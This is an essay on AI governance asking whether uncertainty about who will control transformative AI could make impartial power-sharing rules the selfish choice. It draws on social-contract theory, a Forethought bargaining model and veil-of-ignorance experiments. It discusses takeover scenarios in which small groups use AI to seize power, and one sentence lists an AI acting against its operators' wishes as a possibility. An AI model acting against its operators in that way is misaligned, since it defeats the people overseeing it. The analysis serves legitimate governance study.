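# Do the controllers of advanced AI know they will stay in control? Uncertainty as a motive for impartial rules

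## Who controls advanced AI, and what it means to choose rules without knowing one's place

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment from political philosophy in which a person must choose the rules of a society without knowing what position she will hold in it. She may turn out to be rich or poor, ruler or subject, so she has a selfish reason to choose rules that are tolerable from every position. Philosophers have mostly used the idea to examine what justice requires. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence now also use it to predict behavior. The people who direct the development of the most powerful AI systems cannot be sure they will still be in charge once those systems have remade the economy. If they take that uncertainty seriously, self-interest alone could lead them to support limits on whoever ends up in charge.

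### The controllers and the reach of their rules

The prediction concerns transformative AI, AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its controllers are the people who decide how to build and use the most capable systems: company leaders, heads of state, senior officials and their close allies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) also name politicians and AI company chief executives as the people with the most power over the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

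The group that controls advanced AI may be smaller than an organisation chart suggests. *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, covers the case where a private company builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work). By default, either the chief executive or the company's governance structure would control the system. Even in a company with a working board, the chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the system was running. Forethought tentatively counts this as a reason to prefer a government-led project. Such a project would raise similar worries about who restrains heads of state and officials.

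Rules that controllers set early could last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years, while elections, treaty talks and the training of officials would continue at roughly their present speed. Whoever holds office when the acceleration begins may therefore still hold it when the largest decisions are made. Precedents can persist too. The last major agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's strongest argument is that a small group that used moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company would also control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the earlier balance of power. The argument from precedent is weaker, since a treaty may survive for decades mainly because few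 states have had much to gain by breaking it.

### Imagining that one could be anyone

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each asked what rules a person would choose if she did not know who she was. Harsanyi's chooser assumes she is equally likely to be any of the *n* members of society. If a rule would give them welfare levels u₁, u₂, … uₙ, her expected welfare is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, so she picks the rule with the highest average. Rawls called his version the original position. In it, free and equal parties agree on principles of justice without knowing any of their personal characteristics or their own ideas of a good life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Rawls held that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would instead follow the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best.

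The two methods can disagree. Suppose a society has three positions, and one rule would give their occupants welfare of 9, 9 and 1, while another would give each of them 5. Harsanyi's chooser takes the unequal rule because its average is higher, at 6.3. Rawls's chooser takes the equal rule because its worst-off person gets 5 instead of 1. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) thinks the dispute matters little for constitutional design, since every plausible standard of impartiality condemns the crudest abuses, such as punishing political enemies retroactively or officials enriching themselves. Every plausible standard also condemns many of the worst things a controller of transformative AI might do.

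However, Harsanyi and Rawls both describe a thought experiment, and nothing compels a real chief executive to perform it. One who does so and dislikes the result can ignore it and go on making decisions from their actual position.

### Uncertainty about one's actual future

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock needed no such exercise. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they consider a person who knows who he is and what he wants, and who must choose the voting rule under which his group will take a long series of decisions. If the group has N members, a rule fixes the number Nₐ who have to agree before the group acts. Each possible rule carries two costs for him:

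- External costs are the losses he expects from decisions that others take against his interest. They fall as Nₐ rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because he can then veto anything that harms him.
- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with Nₐ, and rise steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for better terms.

He chooses the rule for which the sum of the two is lowest. Because he cannot tell whether he will win or lose any later vote, the calculation leads him toward a rule that suits people generally. He and his fellows all expect to win some votes and lose others.

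Buchanan and Tullock also worked out when this reasoning fails, and that part of their chapter bears most directly on AI. For a person to back a rule that serves his own faction, he must foresee the issues that will arise and how the generally best rule would settle at least some of them. He must expect to do worse on some of those issues than he would under a rival rule. His gains from the rival rule must exceed his losses on everything else, and the others must agree to it. They grant that a person may often predict particular issues and see a rule that would suit him better, so they rely on the last two conditions to stop him from backing it.

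Agreement is a doubtful safeguard for AI, since a company or a government can decide a great deal about its own systems without asking the people they affect. The remaining safeguard is the controllers' own foresight. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a "constitutional dictator" who could write the rules alone, and observe that even he might choose rules that work well for all groups, unless he were almost omniscient. They also note that he could instead choose a rule that only he decides. That rule serves him for as long as he remains the dictator, but if somebody else may hold the post in ten years, he risks giving that person the same unchecked power.

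This argument depends on how uncertain the chooser is, and Buchanan and Tullock assumed a lot of uncertainty. In the following chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they make him "wholly uncertain" about his future role. They conceded that their analysis has little to offer a sharply divided society in which one group already has the upper hand. Members of a dominant group in power, acting on economic motives alone, "would never rationally choose" rules that gave the less fortunate an equal part in government. They thought movement between groups could reduce this problem, because it keeps coalitions from becoming permanent. Controllers of AI look much like a dominant group, so whether the argument applies to them depends mostly on how easily a person can drop out of that group.

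*The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) argues that people choosing rules in ordinary politics face a "veil of uncertainty" because rules are general and last a long time. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk price supports, since he can see what he would lose, but he may favour a ban on all political interference with prices, because its net effect on him is much harder to work out. The longer a rule will stay in force, the less anyone can predict their own position when it applies. A person who faces such uncertainty tries above all to avoid disaster. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a community that considers picking one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of becoming the dictator, but almost everyone would reject the scheme because the possible losses far outweigh the possible gains.

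Their veil is partial and matches Rawls's only in the limiting case where a person knows nothing about how a rule will affect him. According to Dorn (1987), in *Government, the Economy, and the Constitution*, Buchanan held that the veil of uncertainty can rule out certain arrangements, but that Rawls was wrong to derive specific principles of justice from a veil. For transformative AI, ruling out the worst arrangements would be a large achievement.

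### Veils by design and veils by circumstance

Constitutions sometimes create uncertainty on purpose. Vermeule uses the term "veil rule" for a rule that suppresses self-interest by leaving decision-makers unsure who will gain or lose from their decisions. One method hides a person's identity or attributes, as in Rawls. Real constitutions more often let officials know who they are but make it hard for them to tell whom a decision will benefit. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, so members who vote for a raise cannot be sure of collecting it. Outside constitutions, a stock market regulator who puts her assets in a blind trust does not know which of her decisions will make her richer. Vermeule distinguishes these devices from conflict-of-interest rules, which make the decision-maker certain that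 she will *not* benefit.

A natural veil is uncertainty about one's own future position that comes from circumstances, not from a thought experiment or a procedure designed to produce it. Vermeule's footnotes give an example from the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where some delegates urged the others to weigh the interests of every social class, and of large and small states alike, because their descendants would end up scattered among all of them. The delegates could not predict where their own descendants would end up.

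A designed veil needs an authority that can impose and maintain it, and there may be no such authority above the most powerful people in AI. A natural veil doesn't have to be imposed, but because nobody maintains it, new information or the controllers' own efforts to secure their position can lift it. It also affects only people who recognize that their position is uncertain. An executive who wrongly believes that nobody can dislodge him has no more reason to compromise than one who is right.

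A natural veil covers fewer positions than Rawls's imagined one, behind which the chooser might be anybody. The head of an AI company might realistically become a dismissed executive, a defendant in court or the subject of a government that a rival controls, but he will not become a farm labourer on another continent. An impartial rule is one that its maker would accept in any position it governs, and natural uncertainty gives him a selfish reason to care only about the positions he might actually end up in. Self-interest easily supports protections against arbitrary arrest or confiscation, since a fallen leader needs them as much as anyone, but it may not support a rule that divides the wealth from AI among all the world's people.

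### When the strong have reason to accept fair terms

In an older line of argument, fairness depends on the balance of power. David Hume asked under what conditions people have any use for rules of justice. One condition is scarcity. *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, begins from the contrast between the numberless wants nature has given people and their slender means of meeting them. Another condition is a rough equality of strength. In a later work, Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them. As Annette Baier recounts in *Hume on Resentment*, he thought that our dealings with these creatures could not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality". They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and our kindness would be the only check on what we did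 to them.

Rawls adopted these conditions in *A Theory of Justice* and called them the circumstances of justice. People with different aims live side by side, goods are moderately scarce, and people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. A party that can take everything has no selfish reason to offer the others terms.

Transformative AI threatens this equality, since its owner could have the same power over everyone else that humans had over Hume's helpless creatures. A natural veil can substitute for equality for a while. If two rivals both expect one of them to become dominant but neither knows which, each still has a motive to accept fair terms. They lose that motive when they find out, unless some balance of power remains.

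### Agreements with a closing date

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to AI under the heading "Veil of ignorance". They argue that some valuable agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will hold power after an intelligence explosion, their term for the period in which AI greatly speeds up the progress of AI and of technology generally. In their first example, the United States and China could bind themselves to a promise that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both would gain by agreeing in advance, because each values a guarantee of 20 per cent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of it. Once one had won, it would no longer have an incentive to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) also concludes that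 parties will make such deals early or not at all.

The second example is within one country, the United States. Virtually everyone there might now agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, and society could act on that agreement. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will work harder to keep and extend it, and eventually it will be too late to restrict them.

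In the domestic example, most Americans have practically no chance of taking control themselves, so they don't need a veil of ignorance to oppose a takeover that would make them victims. Consent is harder to get from the few who do have a chance, and the argument persuades them only if they doubt that they would be the ones to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the international case as possible "in principle at least", and they assume that the two states could make their promise binding. That is a large assumption when one of them may later be able to break it without consequences.

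Are the few people who control transformative AI uncertain enough about their own future positions that self-interest would lead them to accept impartial rules while that uncertainty lasts? Five things could keep them uncertain. Their own group may split and expel some of its members. A leader may die or leave, and a successor may take over. A government may seize a private company's systems or gradually take control of them. A rival company or state may get ahead. Or the AI itself may act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop.

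## How uncertainty can make a fair rule the selfish choice

People insure their houses before they know whether lightning will strike. Nobody will insure a house that has already burned down, and an owner who knew his house was safe would not want insurance. Forethought uses this example to explain why rivals in AI might agree to share power before they learn which of them will have it. Its paper on early agreements also includes a small numerical model of the idea, which makes it possible to check how much uncertainty the argument requires and what else it depends on.

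### A gamble for 10,000 units

In the model, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both sides agree on the probability *p* that the United States will win, so China's chance is 1 − *p*. A deal would guarantee each side a share of the 10,000 units.

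Forethought assumes that each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase brings the same benefit. One unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, 100 units are worth 2, and 10,000 units are worth 4. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 adds only about 0.3 to this value, while falling from 10 units to 1 subtracts 1.

Without a deal, the United States can expect a utility of *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 4*p*, and China can expect 4(1 − *p*). The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount a person values as much as the gamble. Here it is the number whose logarithm equals the expected utility, which is 10⁴ᵖ for the United States and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ for China. At even odds, each side's expected utility is 2 and its certainty equivalent is 100 units, even though the gamble yields about 5,000 units on average. An equal division would give each side fifty times its certainty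 equivalent.

The surplus from a deal is the total to be shared minus the sum of the parties' certainty equivalents:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

At even odds the surplus from a deal is 10,000 − 100 − 100 = 9,800. If the United States has a 95 per cent chance of winning, its certainty equivalent rises to 6,309.6 units and China's drops to 1.6, so the surplus is 3,688.8. Both could still gain from a deal, but the United States would refuse any offer below about 63 per cent of the total. Both sides would accept an equal division as long as the favourite's chance of winning is below about 92.5 per cent.

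A large surplus shows that some deal would benefit both sides, but not that the deal would be fair. At even odds, both would prefer any division between 1 and 99 per cent to the race, and most of those divisions are far from fair. A selfish proposer can have reason to choose a fair rule when she doesn't know whether she will win. Suppose the rule says that the winner, whoever it is, keeps *W* units and hands over the rest. At even odds, she does best by setting *W* at 5,000. With an 80 per cent chance of winning she would set it at 8,000, and with a 20 per cent chance she would set it at 2,000. The two sides therefore prefer increasingly different rules as the odds become less even.

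### What waiting costs

Forethought shows that waiting until the odds are clearer destroys value on average. If both sides already use all the information they share, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted their estimate. Today's probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, which makes it a martingale. The surplus is a concave function of the odds, highest at 50 per cent and falling more and more steeply towards either end, so a step towards certainty reduces it by more than an equal step towards even odds increases it.

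Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance today, which makes the surplus about 8,409 units. Over the next year, news will move that chance to either 95 or 65 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus will grow by 1,168 units if the race tightens to 65 per cent and shrink by 4,720 if the lead widens to 95 per cent. On average, the two sides will have about 1,776 fewer units to gain from a deal than they have now.

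The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, the Americans in this example would get about 5,789 units from a deal today and an average of 6,670 from a deal next year. Forethought answers with the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will find an arrangement that avoids the waste. The Chinese can offer a larger share now to compensate the Americans for what they would expect to gain by waiting. Given both sides' dislike of risk, the Americans would accept anything above about 6,500 units today and the Chinese anything above about 2,980. These minimums add up to less than 10,000, so a deal is still possible.

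This reasoning assumes that both sides see the same odds, but rivals in AI keep much of their progress secret. In the model, a deal is still possible when both sides are fairly overconfident. If each side gave itself a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, so a deal could still satisfy both. If each gave itself 95 per cent, they would together want more than 12,600 units, and there would be no deal. The model also treats the odds as fixed, although both sides would probably spend the year trying to improve their own.

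### How much depends on the fear of losing

These results depend heavily on the logarithm. In a smaller example, Forethought uses a gentler curve, the square root. Two people each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25, and whenever one gets the larger amount the other gets the smaller. Each has an expected utility of 7.5. If they agree to pool what they get, each is sure of 62.5 units and a utility of 7.91, which is a modest gain.

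The same square-root curve can replace the logarithm in the contest for 10,000 units. The square root of 10,000 is 100 and the square root of 1 is 1, so at even odds each side's expected utility is 50.5. Its certainty equivalent is 50.5², or about 2,550 units, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900. With linear utility, where each unit is worth as much as the last, each side values the gamble at its average of 5,000.5 units. Together that comes to 10,001 units, one more than there is to share, so there is no surplus.

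| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Surplus, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 | none |
| 90% | 6,016 | 1,763 | none |
| 95% | 3,689 | 930 | none |
| 99% | 879 | 193 | none |

The favourite also becomes less willing to share equally as its chance of winning rises. With square-root utility, it would reject an equal division once that chance passed about 70 per cent.

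The curve that describes the controllers of AI depends on what they want power for. Someone who wants comfort, safety and a secure future for his family is close to the logarithmic case, since a small part of an enormous fortune would buy nearly all of it. Someone who wants to spread a religion, an ideology or a plan for humanity as widely as possible is closer to the linear case, because twice the resources would achieve about twice as much. At even odds, he is indifferent between sharing and gambling, but if he thinks his chance is 51 per cent, he would choose a winner-takes-all rule. A person who cares only about being supreme is even harder to persuade to share, because half of the world's power would be worth nothing to him.

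People with good motives may also want unlimited influence. Forethought points out that the value of additional resources may diminish more slowly for someone with impartial moral aims than for someone who wants them for himself. So a chief executive who sincerely believes he would use AI for everyone's good may be less deterred by the risk of losing than a greedy one.

A deal is still possible when only one side is such a person. If one side has linear utility and the other logarithmic, their certainty equivalents at even odds are about 5,000 and 100 units, so the surplus is again about 4,900. But the side with linear utility will accept no less than half and can hold out for much more. Forethought gives a similar case in which two people are unsure whether both will end up rich or both poor. Annie is indifferent to risk and Bob dislikes it, so she insures him against the poor outcome in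 return for a share of his gains in the rich one. The arrangement is worth 11 units to her and about 4 to him. When people differ in this way, uncertainty produces agreements that favour the less risk-averse person.

Much also depends on how bad losing would be. In the model, the loser keeps almost nothing. If the winner took 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side, still with logarithmic utility, would value the gamble at even odds at 3,000 units, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. An executive who would retire as a billionaire after losing has less reason to seek protection than a ruler who would go to prison.

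### When nobody knows who is stronger

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), studied countries that were leaving dictatorship behind. He defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections", and described democratization as a step by which every group exposes its interests to a competition whose result it cannot know in advance. When an old regime collapses instead of negotiating its exit, he expected the new institutions to depend on whether the groups that write them are equally strong and whether they know it. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science, summarises his three cases:

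- **Known and unequal strength.** The stronger group gets rules that favour it.
- **Known and equal strength.** Civil war may follow. To avoid it, the groups often adopt democracy as a temporary solution, which may not last.
- **Unknown strength.** The groups adopt something close to what Rawls's imagined choosers would want, with many checks and balances. Przeworski expected this outcome to be the most stable.

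These cases separate not knowing who is stronger from being equally strong, which the Forethought model combines at even odds. Groups that know they are equally strong can still fight, and any settlement they reach may be only a truce. Groups that do not know their relative strength have to consider that they may turn out to be the weaker one, and a weak group needs checks and balances. If Przeworski is right, the best time to write rules for transformative AI is before anyone can measure who is ahead, even if the contestants are unequal.

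Some historical work explains lasting constitutions by a visible balance of strength, with no need for uncertainty. In *Power Asymmetries and the Origins of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Corrales (2006) compared constitution-making in Venezuela since the 1940s, in Latin America in the 1990s and in the United States in 1787. He argues that constitutions last when the incumbents are strong and the opposition is only a little weaker. Incumbents who face a weak opposition have no reason to offer it guarantees, and they tend to write constitutions with very powerful presidents.

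Corrales expects incumbents who face a *strong* opposition to avoid an agreement altogether. This is harder to reconcile with the veil, because such incumbents are unsure whether they would win an election and so should be eager for rules that protect losers. The difference probably depends on what happens without an agreement. In Forethought's model, the contest will produce a winner whether or not the two sides reach a deal, so neither can keep what it has by refusing to negotiate. An incumbent government can often refuse and stay in office. Controllers of AI who believe they can put off the contest and remain in charge are in the incumbent's position, so uncertainty about who would win may not motivate them to accept impartial rules.

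### What else has to be true

Uncertainty makes a fair rule the selfish choice only if four conditions hold. The people writing the rule must be unsure of their future position, and they must dislike the risk enough to give up something for protection. The rule must still bind after the uncertainty has gone, and somebody or something must be able to enforce it.

Buchanan's standard example of real uncertainty, according to a post on the economics website Econlib, comes from the rules on liability for accidents. People do not know whether they will cause the next accident or suffer it, so nearly all can agree on terms. This kind of uncertainty seems to be common when people write constitutions. *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (Imbeau and Jacob 2015) collects nine case studies of constitution-making, and the economist Roger Congleton reports that its contributors generally found considerable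 uncertainty among the negotiators. The heads of AI companies and governments may or may not feel as unsure.

People can also be too uncertain. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, studied Eastern Europe after communism, where politicians could not agree on what was happening. They argue that standard theories underestimate how hard it is for people in such a period to connect their present choices with their future interests. An official who cannot tell how a rule on AI would affect him in *any* position has no selfish reason to support or oppose it.

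How long the rule lasts matters because protection that ends before anyone wins is worthless. But parties who are unsure of their future may hesitate to bind themselves for long. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. A fixed term would be riskier in an AI agreement. Whoever was stronger at renewal would get better terms, so both sides might start racing for that position well before the date, and the original agreement could collapse.

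Calvert and Johnson note that a constitution, unlike a contract, has to hold without an outside authority to punish whoever breaks it. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, compares elections to repeated coin tosses, in which the losers accept the result because they expect to win eventually. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have no need to give the losers another chance.

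### Whom such a rule protects

In the Forethought model, the 10,000 units go to the two players. Neither player's certainty equivalent depends on anyone else's prospects, so an agreement that gave the rest of the world nothing would count as a complete success. Forethought describes the deals it has in mind as voluntary commitments that hurt nobody else. It suggests that the parties might spend part of the surplus on goods that benefit everyone, but the selfish argument gives them no reason to do so.

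The same thing would happen inside one country. If the heads of two AI companies feared only each other, they could agree that whoever loses will keep his fortune and his freedom, and each would accept that rule as winner or loser. The rule would be impartial between the two of them, but it would do nothing for employees, customers or voters, because neither man expects to end up in their position.

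Constitutional history has many such omissions. Corrales finds that fair representation is not enough to protect small opposition parties, since they have few seats and little to bargain with. An agreement that satisfies the government and its main rivals can leave them with nothing they wanted. He also cites the Frankfurt Constituent Assembly of 1848, which was elected by universal manhood suffrage but included no peasants and very few shopkeepers. A reader of the Econlib post raised the earlier case of Magna Carta, in which the barons secured the rights of free tenants against the king, while unfree tenants remained under the courts of their local lords.

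The protections that a fallen leader needs can still help the public, since it is hard to build an independent court that serves only former ministers. But if leaders can protect themselves privately, by granting themselves immunity from prosecution or moving their money abroad, fear of losing office gives them little reason to defend courts that protect everyone.

### General words with partial effects

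Buchanan hoped that requiring rules to be general would stop the people who write them from favouring themselves. Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, describes Buchanan's proposal to write this principle into the American Constitution. Buchanan supported an amendment, first suggested by the economist Friedrich Hayek, that would forbid Congress to authorize "any discriminatory measures of coercion". The judge Alex Kozinski replied that all government action discriminates. Even a uniform tax falls more heavily on some people than on others.

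People writing a rule can favor themselves without knowing their exact future positions if they know which group they will belong to. Suppose that three large AI companies help write a licensing law. None of them knows which will be ahead in ten years, but each is confident that it will still be one of the large companies. They can all support a safety test that applies to every developer and costs more than a small one can afford. The law would be fair among the three because none knows which will lead, but their confidence that they will stay large would lead them to use it to shut out smaller competitors.

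A rule that was fair when it was written can also come to mean something else. Young's main example is the clause that allows Congress to regulate commerce among the states. In 1824 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a monopoly that a state had granted over shipping between states. "Commerce" then meant something close to trade. From the 1930s the Court accepted a much wider meaning, though the wording had not changed, and Congress gained power over almost any economic activity, which it could use to favour particular groups. For AI this danger is greatest after the uncertainty ends, because the winner will have the strongest interest in reinterpreting the rule and the most influence over those who interpret it.

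Young suggests relying more on rules of procedure, which leave less room for interpretation. For example, the provision that each state shall have two senators who serve for six years is hard to reinterpret. By the same reasoning, a rule that two separate bodies must approve the release of a powerful AI system would probably hold up better than a duty to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Young also cites a study by Stefan Voigt and Jerg Gutmann, who found that writing property rights into a constitution had little connection with whether people had those rights in practice, unless the courts were strongly independent.

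Procedural rules can be evaded. Before 1913, state legislatures elected U.S. senators, but in some western states legislators pledged to support the candidate whom voters preferred. Reinterpreting a rule does not always help the powerful, either. The First Amendment gave little protection to political speech until the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court, whose judges the government could not simply overrule, began to interpret the same words broadly.

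## What experiments and past rulers show

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested the veil of ignorance by asking volunteers to choose rules for dividing money without knowing which share they would receive. The volunteers usually chose rules that protected whoever received the least. Rulers who faced real uncertainty have often behaved differently, because many of them did not believe they could lose.

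### Voting on incomes before the draw

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions, that people behind the veil of ignorance would agree unanimously and that they would choose the principle that does most for the worst-off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) describes the full series of experiments, which used groups of five in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Poland.

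Each group discussed four ways of distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average but guarantee everyone a minimum, or maximize the average but limit the gap between top and bottom. The experimenters then picked a distribution that fitted the group's choice, assigned each member an income from it by lot, and paid them accordingly. In some sessions, members instead earned their incomes at a task, but they chose the principle before they knew what the task was.

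Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters had inadvertently cut off discussion after five minutes. Rawls was right that people would agree, but only one of the 81 groups that made a choice adopted his principle. Ten chose the highest average income, and about three in four chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. The North American groups set that minimum at roughly $10,000 to $11,000 a year on average, close to the poverty line of the time, while the Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

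The volunteers insured themselves against poverty but did not cap high incomes, which fits Brennan and Buchanan's expectation that people who are unsure of their future try above all to avoid disaster. If controllers of AI reasoned the same way, they would agree more readily to protect the loser's life, liberty and property than to limit the winner's power.

### Imagining oneself as the patient

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, Americans chose whether a $200 donation should go to curing two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. Half of them first did a veil-of-ignorance exercise. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), they imagined having a one in three chance of being the American patient and a two in three chance of being an Indian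 one. They then made the real choice, knowing who they were, and the researchers carried out the decision of one participant picked at random. Those who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

The exercise had similar effects on responses to a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a question about policy for self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues report that neither anchoring on the numbers nor a general habit of taking other people's perspective explains the results.

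Huang, Bernhard and colleagues later studied a question in which participants had a personal stake. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, they asked who should get a ventilator when hospitals ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic. They ran the study with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276. Older participants normally opposed a policy that favoured the young, but they supported it after considering which policy they would want if they did not know their own age.

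These results are about moral reflection. An American donor runs no risk of becoming a blind patient in India, and no participant's answer decided who got a ventilator. A leader willing to imagine being in anyone's position might well become more impartial, but the experiments give a selfish leader no reason to try.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in Britain. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. In most of the studies, participants believed that the other three members were people, though they were bots. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible for the group, which meant helping the members with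 the richest fields, or help those who had started with the least. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards.

The researchers measured the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, about 72 per cent would do so behind the veil. The researchers then moved each participant to a new field and asked them which principle they would choose now. Some people had a selfish reason to switch, and the last column compares how often those who first chose behind the veil stuck to their principle.

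| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect of the veil on helping the worst-off | Effect of the veil on keeping one's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task, described in words and charts | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat, registered in advance | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game, registered in advance | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | not significant |
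| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | not significant | not significant |

The two large studies deserve the most trust. The effect in the first is much bigger but very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 37.6.

In the second study, 66 per cent of the participants who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil still chose to do so when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. This gives some hope that people will keep their promises after the uncertainty ends, but the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle.

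The most awkward result for the argument about AI controllers concerns motives. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness explained 51 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. If so, it would have less effect on a leader who cared only about his own prospects. The measure of fairness is open to doubt, though, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just helped the weakest will naturally call that fair. The veil also had an effect in the fourth study, where there were no other people to treat fairly, which suggests that some participants were simply protecting themselves.

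### What the laboratory leaves out

The largest harvest bonus in the AI experiments was £1.50, so participants gave up far less by being generous than a ruler would by giving up power. The experiments therefore probably overstate how generous rulers would be. Larger stakes could also strengthen the selfish motive, since nobody needs insurance against losing £1.50 but a leader may badly need it against prison, so the experiments may understate how much rulers would give up for safety.

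Volunteers also receive their positions by lot, whereas leaders usually believe they earned theirs. Frohlich and Oppenheimer discuss the worry that people who accept redistribution before knowing their incomes may feel entitled to the money once they have worked for it. A founder who has spent ten years building an AI company would probably feel more entitled than a student after an hour in a laboratory.

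The most important difference is that an experimenter imposes the veil. Volunteers who know that a lottery will decide their income cannot reasonably expect to get the highest one. Rulers have to estimate their own chances, and nobody corrects them. Even in the laboratory, some people's preferences were affected by their confidence about their lives outside. One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's subjects opposed average incomes because he was "planning to be making a hell of a lot of money" after the age of fifty. Another was fairly sure of earning well in ordinary life but had no idea what skills the experiment would reward, so he wanted a guarantee.

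A person's actual uncertainty is the chance, on the best available evidence, that he will end up in a different position from the one he expects. His felt uncertainty is his own estimate of that chance. Only felt uncertainty can change what he chooses. In Forethought's model with logarithmic values, a ruler with an even chance of winning would gain greatly from an equal share, but he will turn it down if he believes his chance is 95 per cent.

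### Do rule-makers notice that they could lose?

Some critics doubt that a veil of uncertainty has much influence on real constitutions. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Magna Carta Club* on Bet On It, accepts that it may apply to some rules but argues that "most constitutional rules are about permanently locking in existing political advantages". He drew his evidence from the United States Constitution and proposed to test his view against Buchanan's by reading Magna Carta paragraph by paragraph. One chapter of Imbeau and Jacob's collection examines whether uncertainty about the future led the American framers to serve the general interest. Both explanations may be partly right. A delegate in 1787 could be unsure which state or faction would dominate and still be confident that he would keep his property, at a time when voting generally required property and probably no more than half of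 adult men could vote.

Rulers who were about to lose power altogether offer a harder test, since they had the most to gain from protecting themselves. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined how countries became democratic between 1800 and 2015. He found 316 episodes using eight definitions of democratization and kept 270 after removing those that matched no identifiable reform. He wrote a history of each from a pool of more than 2,000 sources and asked whether the rulers had chosen democracy deliberately, for example to prevent a revolution or end a deadlock. He also looked for ten types of mistake, defining a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler worse prospects than some other feasible choice. Examples include calling an avoidable election, alienating the army, and making concessions that strengthened the opposition. He counted only the judgments he rated probable or very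 probable on a five-point confidence scale.

On average across the eight definitions, 74 per cent of democratizations followed at least one significant mistake by those in power, with a range of 67 to 85 per cent. Rulers chose democracy without such a mistake in 23 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 3 per cent they fell without making a clear error. Only about one case in six fits a compromise between deadlocked groups, which comes closest to a bargain under uncertainty, and some of those cases also began with a mistake.

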